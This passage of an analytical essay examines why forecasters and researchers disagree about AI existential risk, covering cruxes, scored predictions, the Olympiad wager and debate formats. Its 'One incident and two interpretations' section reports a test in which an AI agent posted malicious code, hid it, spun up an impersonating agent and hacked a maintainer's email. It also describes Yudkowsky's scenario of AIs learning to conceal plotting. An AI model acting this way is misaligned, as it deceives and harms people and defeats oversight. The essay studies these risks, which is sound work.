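| Sceptics | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Sceptics | Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical |
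| Sceptics | People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Sceptics | There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm many people | Not a main theme |
| Sceptics | 2100 is too soon | Not a main theme |
| Concerned | Survival requires many things to go right | Not a main theme |
| Concerned | Base rates are hard to use for transformative technology | Base rates are hard to use in unprecedented situations |
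| Concerned | Progress is fast | Progress is fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Concerned | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Concerned | Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Concerned | Short-term incentives make developers incautious | Incentives may make developers less cautious |

By this rough count, nine of the twelve arguments came through, which is a good result for opponents on any subject. But the missing ones matter, because much of the sceptics' case is that dangerous AI will take longer to arrive, and much of the concerned group's case is that disaster will happen unless people prevent it. The sceptics also often listed, as a reason for concern, that people should be cautious about terrible outcomes even when these are unlikely. The concerned group, who didn't think disaster was unlikely,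 gave this argument much less weight. Participants may still have understood the missing arguments and left them out because they thought them weak, since the survey asked for the best arguments.

The researchers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, but some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. The researchers call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. They also acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer than eight weeks. Ngo thought he lacked this understanding in 2021, when he could outline Yudkowsky's views but had not absorbed them.

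Recruitment limits the result in other ways. The sceptics had all been through the tournament, so anyone it had persuaded to take the risk more seriously was less likely to be among them. They weren't unusual for superforecasters, though, whose median forecast was already below 1%. Nearly all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so the study can't separate the effect of people's opinions from the effect of their training. It also did more to expose sceptics to the concerned side's arguments than the reverse, so it is better evidence that sceptics can hear the other side at length and keep their views than that concerned participants can.

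### What a crux can and can't do

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happens by 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers chose the most promising and asked participants how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes, and a few took about an hour.

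Rosenberg and colleagues describe two questions, each as informative as a typical participant's best crux and each with a 20% chance of a yes. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. A sceptic at 1% would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. These are separate questions for separate people, but if they were one shared question, the more likely answer, no, would move the two further apart, which shows why good cruxes may not bring people together.

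| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24.0 |
| After a yes (20% likely) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 |
| After a no (80% likely) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 |
| Average, weighted by likelihood | 25% | 1% | 24.0 |

A yes would narrow the gap to 2.8 points, but a no is four times as likely and would widen it to 29.3, so on average the gap stays at 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3). When two people give the same probability of a yes to any shared question, the average gap can't fall below today's, because each person's possible later estimates average out to their current one. The average gap can rise if one of the answers would reverse which person has the higher estimate.

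The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. They add up how much each person's forecasting score would improve by adopting the other's probability if the other is right. This equals the gap between the probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. On that scale the shared question does worse, raising expected disagreement from 0.36 to 0.47, or by about 30%. The same question would give the concerned participant about 5% of the information they would get from learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe, and the sceptic nearly 10%. Evidence can therefore inform both people while increasing their disagreement.

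A crux can narrow the expected gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about the answer. The study's best example was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other that resolves by 2030. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

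The median pair for this question were a sceptic at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would barely change their forecast if it happened. Yael gave it 31.5%, and would move up to 30.5% if it happened and down to 19.4% if it didn't. The researchers combined the two probabilities into one of about 22%, and report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a narrowing of 1.2 points, or 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a narrowing closer to one point, so almost all of the disagreement remains on either calculation.

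Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's probability of 31.5% is correct and falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is. So the pair should expect to converge only to the extent that Yael overestimates the chance of the finding. The group medians follow the same pattern. Without the finding, the concerned would go from 25% to about 23%. With it, the sceptics would go from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance.

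There are reasons to distrust the precise figures. The researchers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. Concerned participants' median forecast of an existential catastrophe, if the disasters happened, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The disasters went from a reason for more concern to a reason for less. Concerned participants also tended to predict that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but some later lowered them because of new interest in AI policy. If people are bad at predicting what would change their minds, some real cruxes may have looked unimportant. The researchers also didn't ask what would happen if several of the events occurred together, which could matter far more than any one of them.

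### Whose opinions counted as evidence

The next table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before considering these questions, the median concerned participant put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe forecast if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe forecast if it happens: sceptics |
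|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Superforecasters become at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
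| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five alignment researchers, a group that included Ngo, Shah and Soares, halved their estimates, the concerned would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their views at all. One sceptic explained that the researchers' thinking was so different that their changing their minds might mean little.

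The researchers think trust in other people's judgement is a more likely explanation for this than loyalty. People whose judgement you trust rarely change their minds without good reason, so when they do, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. You can't infer this about people whose reasoning you think is flawed. That fits the distrust between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, when neither treated the other's confidence as good evidence. It also explains how people can understand an opponent's argument without treating the opponent's belief in it as evidence.

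The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AIs that had actually tried to gain power, so answering one group's questions would often be of little use to the other. Some popular topics, such as faster economic growth in the next few years, mattered to hardly anyone.

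People on the same side could also read the same event in opposite ways. Two concerned participants disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent's forecast would rise to 60%, because such growth would show that AI had become very powerful. Stella's would fall to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so the growth would show that people could control powerful AI. Across both groups, ten participants would raise their forecasts, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. The concerned participants also disagreed on the METR question. Most would become more worried if an AI showed those abilities, but Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to have them would probably hide them.

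### A smaller gap over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. The researchers then asked about extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a world in which AI makes most people miserable (below 4 out of 10 on a scale of life satisfaction). These are the median chances that at least one of them happens:

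| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. (The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The survey changed both the outcome and the period, so its results don't show that the groups disagree only about timing. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final odds were 208 times the sceptics'. For a wider set of outcomes, which includes disasters that humanity could survive, they were about 6.5 times the sceptics' by 2100 and about 1.6 times over a thousand years. Measured in odds, most of the gap disappears when the question is widened. Measured in percentage points, widening the question increases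 the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period then reduces it to 10. Timing and severity both matter, and which matters more depends on whether the gap is measured in odds or percentage points.

However, the two sides weren't just arguing about whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. These forecasts are closer than the ones they gave for existential catastrophe, but still far apart.

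Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI without widely deploying it, compared with 4% among the concerned.

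### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The researchers thought many of the arguments stemmed from more general beliefs about how to predict the future. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of theoretical reasoning rarely match what happens. They also expected people to react to danger. The concerned participants thought of the arrival of humans, which had often been fatal for less intelligent species, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument about a situation without precedent.

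Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two sides calculate the risk differently. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiply their probabilities. Concerned people tend to list the things that must go right for it to survive, and multiply those. With three independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 12.5% chance of extinction. The other method gives a 12.5% chance of survival, or an 87.5% chance of extinction. Teshi could explain both methods clearly, but understanding them doesn't settle whether one success is enough to save humanity or one failure is enough to doom it.

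This explanation has less direct support than the others, because the researchers noticed the pattern while reading the discussions and did not set out to test it. They argue that if the groups disagreed only about facts concerning AI, learning a new fact would have changed people's minds. But they also note that participants got little new evidence from each other's comments, so two people with different starting points and the same general outlook might have moved just as little. A better test, which the researchers list as future work, would be to check whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them on other subjects.

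### The experts who hadn't heard the arguments

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, seems to suggest the opposite, because the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and a third for the alignment problem. (The abstract's figure of 21% for those who had heard of instrumental convergence contradicts the survey's table.) Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

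The survey shows that many experts haven't engaged with the arguments, but it is weaker evidence that doing so would change their minds. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because it is their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were worried. This small group could therefore account for much of the link between familiarity and worry. Many respondents who knew little of the vocabulary also took the danger seriously, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

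Both findings can be true because they are about different people. Most of Field's respondents had spent little time on the case for concern, while the median sceptic in the 2023 study had spent 80 hours on it and on the forecasts. Several of those sceptics named instrumental convergence among the best arguments against their own view. Ignorance can't be the main reason for their low forecasts, but it may partly explain why many machine learning researchers aren't worried. The Harvard audience's response is consistent with this, since most newcomers became more worried and the self-described experts didn't. Explaining instrumental convergence might well change the mind of a professor who has never heard of it, but it will probably have much less effect on a superforecaster who can already explain it.

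## Did later events bring the sides closer?

People in the 2023 study mostly exchanged arguments, so they may have kept disagreeing because they had few new facts to offer. AI development has since produced much more evidence. If a lack of evidence kept the debaters from agreeing, those who argued in 2008 and 2021 should agree more now.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023 one reader searched about 700 pages of argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky for predictions that the previous fifteen years had tested. For each one, the reader asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five had fairly clear answers:

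| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or a scanned human brain running on a computer? | The scanned brain, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Will it be easy to move learned knowledge between AIs? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
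| Will improvements to one AI's design help other AIs? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| What matters more, computing power or better algorithms? | Computing power, along with accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |

The reader concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a fair judge could call the result anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The question about scanned brains counts for little because both men had said they were very unsure about timing. By 2011, Hanson had already acknowledged that Cyc's creator might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format.

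Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before, and for years afterwards the computing power used in training doubled about every six months.

Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a language model that took enormous computing power to train. That is true of small models, but they were much weaker than the best models of 2023, and Yudkowsky had been talking about a mind that could learn as well as a person.

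The 2008 exchange had narrowed to how easily improvements to one AI would pass to others, so the two predictions about sharing matter most. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. They did so mostly on one type of neural network, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. It is less clear that he was right about sharing learned knowledge. Averaging two networks can combine what they know, but generally only if they began their training together, and commenters objected that developers mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

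Yudkowsky and Hanson have each interpreted later events in their own favour. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design can do without most of what people have learned. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models then gave Hanson a better example, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that AI used so much computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He also said he had argued to Hanson that humans can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars, so general ability should be possible in AI too. A search of the book did not find this argument.

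One reviewer of the scoring said that if people still seriously dispute whether a prediction came true, it may have been no better than astrology. That is too harsh on the predictions about Cyc and computing power, but fair to several others. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether AI needed a few big insights or thousands of small ones. The reviewer thought Hanson was right if the question was how much work AI takes, and Yudkowsky was right if it was how simple the finished design is.

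The scoring shows no sign that the two men's conclusions had converged. The reader estimated that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. A commenter recalled Hanson giving about 30% to human extinction within a year of human-level AI, and others noted that Hanson would accept some futures that Yudkowsky would call doom. The predictions Yudkowsky got wrong were about how people would reach powerful AI, so he can be wrong about them and still believe that it will kill everyone. But these errors should lower his confidence somewhat, because he had based his view of computing power on human evolution and the sizes of human and chimpanzee brains, and he uses much the same evidence to argue that AI will be dangerous.

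### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided arguments over interpretation by agreeing on a test in advance. The test was how well AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out their predictions. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

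They bet credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would double Yudkowsky's credit relative to Christiano's, a change information theorists call one bit. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credit would grow by a factor of only 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Readers objected that even one bit was too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano mostly agreed.

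One bit is also small compared with the disagreements in this debate. At the end of the 2023 study, the two groups' median odds of catastrophe were 7.7 doublings apart. Closing that gap would take about eight results as strong as this one, all pointing the same way, and they would have to be evidence about catastrophe rather than school mathematics.

Christiano said beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise the probability he gave to transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and to a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said the wager couldn't test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems.

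Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on the Olympiad, which was only loosely connected to their main dispute, because they could not find a better test. Yudkowsky had named events that seemed more likely to him if Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year. But Christiano did not expect programmers to earn that much either, and he thought a model that expensive would come only after people had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found nothing suitable that would resolve in time.

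Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. At the time, the market put the chance of a gold at 45%. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold threshold exactly. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) describes how both used language models that solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky won on the medal, but neither system solved the sixth problem, so the event to which Christiano had given 4% did not happen. A commenter on Christiano's original post reports that the market paid out on "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

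The manner of the win was also a surprise, as Christiano had thought a gold would most likely come from a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with a low threshold. He had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard and unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The unsolved sixth problem was a hard one in combinatorics, so that part of his judgement held up.

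People who agreed about the result still disagreed about its importance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* put more weight on the method, because OpenAI had used a general-purpose model, and techniques that work for proofs might work for many other tasks. Both can be right, since the first is about the problems' difficulty and the second is about possible other uses of the techniques.

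### How the tournament forecasters did

The 2022 tournament provides a broader test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
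| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The calculation used for the wager also shows how strongly these results favour the experts. The experts had given the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, or six doublings. The true figure is lower, though it still favours the experts. The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together.

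On other subjects, the more cautious forecasts were more accurate. Both superforecasters and experts expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' forecasts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

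The institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters had worried more or less about long-term risks, and found no significant correlation. So neither sceptics nor concerned people can claim that better forecasters tend to agree with them.

This is only weak evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, and such questions can't measure how well someone foresees rare upheavals. The AI questions come closer to doing so, but there are only four.

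Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a closer link between predicted test scores and expectations about timing. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, who had publicly argued that human-level AI was several decades away, disagreed with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Their disagreement was largely about how to interpret the tests, which no score could settle, since Erdil thought high scores were weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Lifland did.

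Erdil may have moved somewhat since then. In his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI research would speed up explosively within three years. That estimate is consistent with thinking human-level AI is most likely decades away, but it allows a much higher chance of an early surprise than his earlier position suggested.

### Agreement about speed without agreement about control

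Christiano's view has changed a great deal. In 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. Four years later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned in Toronto the same month of a high risk of takeover within three years.

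He has also drawn practical conclusions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him saying of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." He wants them to wait until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the labs could no longer afford to slow down even if they saw it going wrong. (Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview as a private citizen.)

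This brings Christiano much closer to Yudkowsky on speed than he was in 2021, when he expected a few years of obvious warning. Yudkowsky's arguments probably deserve only part of the credit, since Christiano seems to be responding to events. He told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical one to a severe one within the next six to twelve months, and that it had been on his mind especially in the last few weeks.

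Christiano and Yudkowsky remain far apart on control. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but he hopes that AIs will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. Yudkowsky rejected a similar hope of Ngo's in 2021. Their numbers aren't directly comparable, because a takeover as Christiano defines it need not kill everyone. Wells quotes him as saying it is "reasonably likely many people would die".

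At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He also said that superintelligence is now closer than he ever believed. But he relied on comparison to argue about control. He said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and he likened human oversight of AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Yudkowsky used the same kind of comparison in 2008, and a sceptic can still reply that AI systems, unlike adults, are designed.

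Faster progress affects people differently depending on what they already believe about control. Christiano already thought that powerful AI might be dangerous, so learning that it could arrive within a year raised his estimate of the near-term risk. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If this happened in 2030, there would be less time to prepare, but the sceptics could still believe that people will manage. Pinker's objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity is even harder to test this way, because an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is compatible with it.

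### One incident and two interpretations

In his Toronto lecture, Christiano described a test that the UK AI Security Institute had run on Anthropic's Claude earlier in 2026. By Field's account, an agent (an AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the malicious request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

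Christiano used this as an example of how AIs learn to game the process that grades them. Developers reward a model for scoring well on a task, not for helping, so it may learn to treat people as obstacles to a high score. The story also fits Soares's laser analogy, in which people who interfere are one more disturbance to correct for. Nobody told the agent to deceive the maintainer, but doing so helped it finish the task.

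A sceptic could accept every detail without becoming alarmed. The agent was trying to complete a task people had given it, and the account gives no sign that it wanted power for its own sake. The institute was running the test to find such behaviour, and found it. Under LeCun's step-by-step approach, the incident is a fault to correct before building anything stronger. Manipulating one maintainer is also far easier than defeating a whole society that is resisting.

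The incident should change minds only if one side had considered it much less likely than the other. Suppose (with invented numbers) that people agree such an incident was 90% likely by 2026 if AI is heading for catastrophe and 80% likely if it isn't. The incident should multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by 1.125. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to about 0.14%, and a concerned person at 20% would move to about 22%. A sceptic who had called such behaviour nearly impossible should move much further, but a sceptic who expected early AIs to have serious faults has little reason to change their estimate.

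Even if such incidents stopped, that might not settle the matter either. In September 2021, in written comments to the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky described how an AI might turn against its makers. He thought it would more likely than not see the benefit of taking over before it realised it should hide its plans, so people might see it plotting. He expected them to find some excuse to carry on and, if the plotting then stopped, to congratulate themselves on their training when the AI had in fact learned to conceal its intentions.

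On this view, frequent incidents are a bad sign, and an end to incidents may be one too. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by treating every incident that testers catch as proof that oversight works, and every quiet year as proof that AI is safe. Evidence could still weaken either position. Yudkowsky allowed that people might someday read an AI's thoughts well enough to catch it deciding to hide, though he considered this far beyond the methods of 2021. That ability could also show that an AI had stopped deceiving people for the right reasons. Without it, testers could train an agent not to deceive maintainers, then give it unfamiliar tasks with no sign that anyone was watching. If it went back to lying, a sceptic would find it harder to call the original incident a fault that developers had corrected.

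## Did written, live or mediated exchanges do better?

New evidence changes little when each side interprets it in its own way, but the format of an argument may also make agreement harder. Pinker gave this as his reason for turning down Alexander's challenge in September 2026. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they reduce a complicated subject to two positions, reward clever put-downs, bring out the urge to dominate and depend on who is in the audience. In the only one he had done, the writer Malcolm Gladwell, arguing the other side, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate.

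Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him on stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

### Arguing in writing

People debating in writing can take their time and quote each other exactly. Alexander quoted Pinker's first argument before answering it, and he found remarks by Pinker from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that he read as doubting that AI would get much better. In a live debate, they could have spent the evening arguing over what Pinker had said.

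But writers can also choose which of an opponent's claims to answer. Pinker opened his long reply with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander's estimate of the risk, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three, covers every way AI could wipe out humanity, not just this one. The exchange also became personal. Alexander announced that he would move on from the arguments to "directly impugning your honor", and Pinker used "Really? Really?" as his first heading.

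*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a parody in which the novelist judges the exchange. The fictional Rand finds that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban, and that they disagree only about what kind of thing AI is. That would be real progress if the two men accepted it, but an outsider's parody doesn't show that they would.

Blog posts with comments can clear up small misunderstandings quickly. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "unfriendly" differently. Hanson applied it to an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky commented that he used it to describe an AI's goals and behaviour, so an AI more powerful than all others could still be friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every item on Hanson's list of things that help one competitor pull ahead,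 and suggested more, many of which Hanson added.

Larger misunderstandings lasted for years. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's "one true analogy" was with the farming and industrial revolutions, and that Hanson thought a future of many competing AIs living near subsistence was too inevitable and too proper to be worth fighting. By then they had exchanged dozens of posts and debated in person, but Hanson replied in 2013 that this did not describe his position well, and he summarized it again.

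The 2021 chats were faster, because Ngo could follow each answer with a narrower question. But Yudkowsky noted that he had come with points to make, while Ngo had come with questions, which probably helps explain why they spent so much time on Yudkowsky's ideas. Ngo left with a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, but the format didn't require Yudkowsky to outline Ngo's.

### What audience votes can show

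Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live for about ninety minutes in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry did. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson won, although his side had seven fewer votes than before the debate.

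The moderator called this a "highly unscientific tally". A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that 20 votes had disappeared while the margin had moved by only six, which makes it hard to name a winner. The moderator also said that many more people were now undecided, and Hanson told the audience, "Good. You should be undecided." If all the missing voters became undecided, nearly a quarter of those who had taken a side no longer held one. That may be a better result than a win for either speaker. It is also unusual: Econlib quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok as observing that the number of undecided people normally falls a lot in such debates.

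At the Munk Debate in 2023, 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and 92% said they could change their minds. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down, so people voted by email afterwards. The video showed 61% in favour at the end, but the final count was 64%. Munk Debates recorded a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

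The organisers went further when Munk Debates reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote doesn't show that, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. Even if exactly the same people voted both times, very different amounts of switching would fit the result:

| Switched to "against" (share of audience) | Switched to "for" | Final support | Total who switched |
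|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 64% | 3% |
| 6.7% | 3.3% | 63.6% | 10% |
| 36% | 33% | 64% | 69% |

In the middle row, a tenth of each camp changes sides. The side with more supporters loses more of them, so the vote moves towards an even split even though both sides argued equally well. Hanson said contrarians usually "win" such votes, and gave his debate with the economist Bryan Caplan as another example. Caplan's votes fell from 42 to 25, while Hanson's rose from 10 to 20. Econlib quoted a debater who had won such a vote and who noted that someone defending a position nobody holds at the start can't lose.

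The email vote could also have shown support falling from 67% to 64% even if nobody in Toronto changed their mind, provided supporters of the motion were 12% less likely than opponents to answer the email. The debate may therefore have persuaded nobody, or it may have persuaded many people in both directions. To tell these possibilities apart, organisers would need to match each person's two votes and survey similar people who did not see the debate.

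Matching the votes wouldn't show why people changed their minds. One of von Wendt's readers shifted towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the reader already knew and agreed with. Von Wendt speculated that LeCun had benefited from sitting beside Mitchell, whose flat dismissal of the danger made him look moderate. *This House Debates AI*, a study of 100 debates between a language model and experienced human debaters, found that raters' opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they thought had won. The winner's arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have picked the side they had come to agree with as the winner.

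### Can live argument isolate a crux?

Live debaters can challenge each other at once, so they may find the source of a disagreement faster than people who write. In the 2011 debate, an audience member suggested that it mattered whether AI needed a few key insights or many small ones, because many small ones would take longer to accumulate. Hanson agreed, and added that small insights also leak to other teams. Soon afterwards he compared intelligence to New York's greatness, which he thought came from thousands of small things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a design and a function. Within days Hanson wrote a post saying that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the design of thinking are. He listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting big ones, with a reply to each, and five reasons of his own for thinking them rare. He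 had not changed his mind, but his post explained the dispute to readers more clearly than the debate's vote did.

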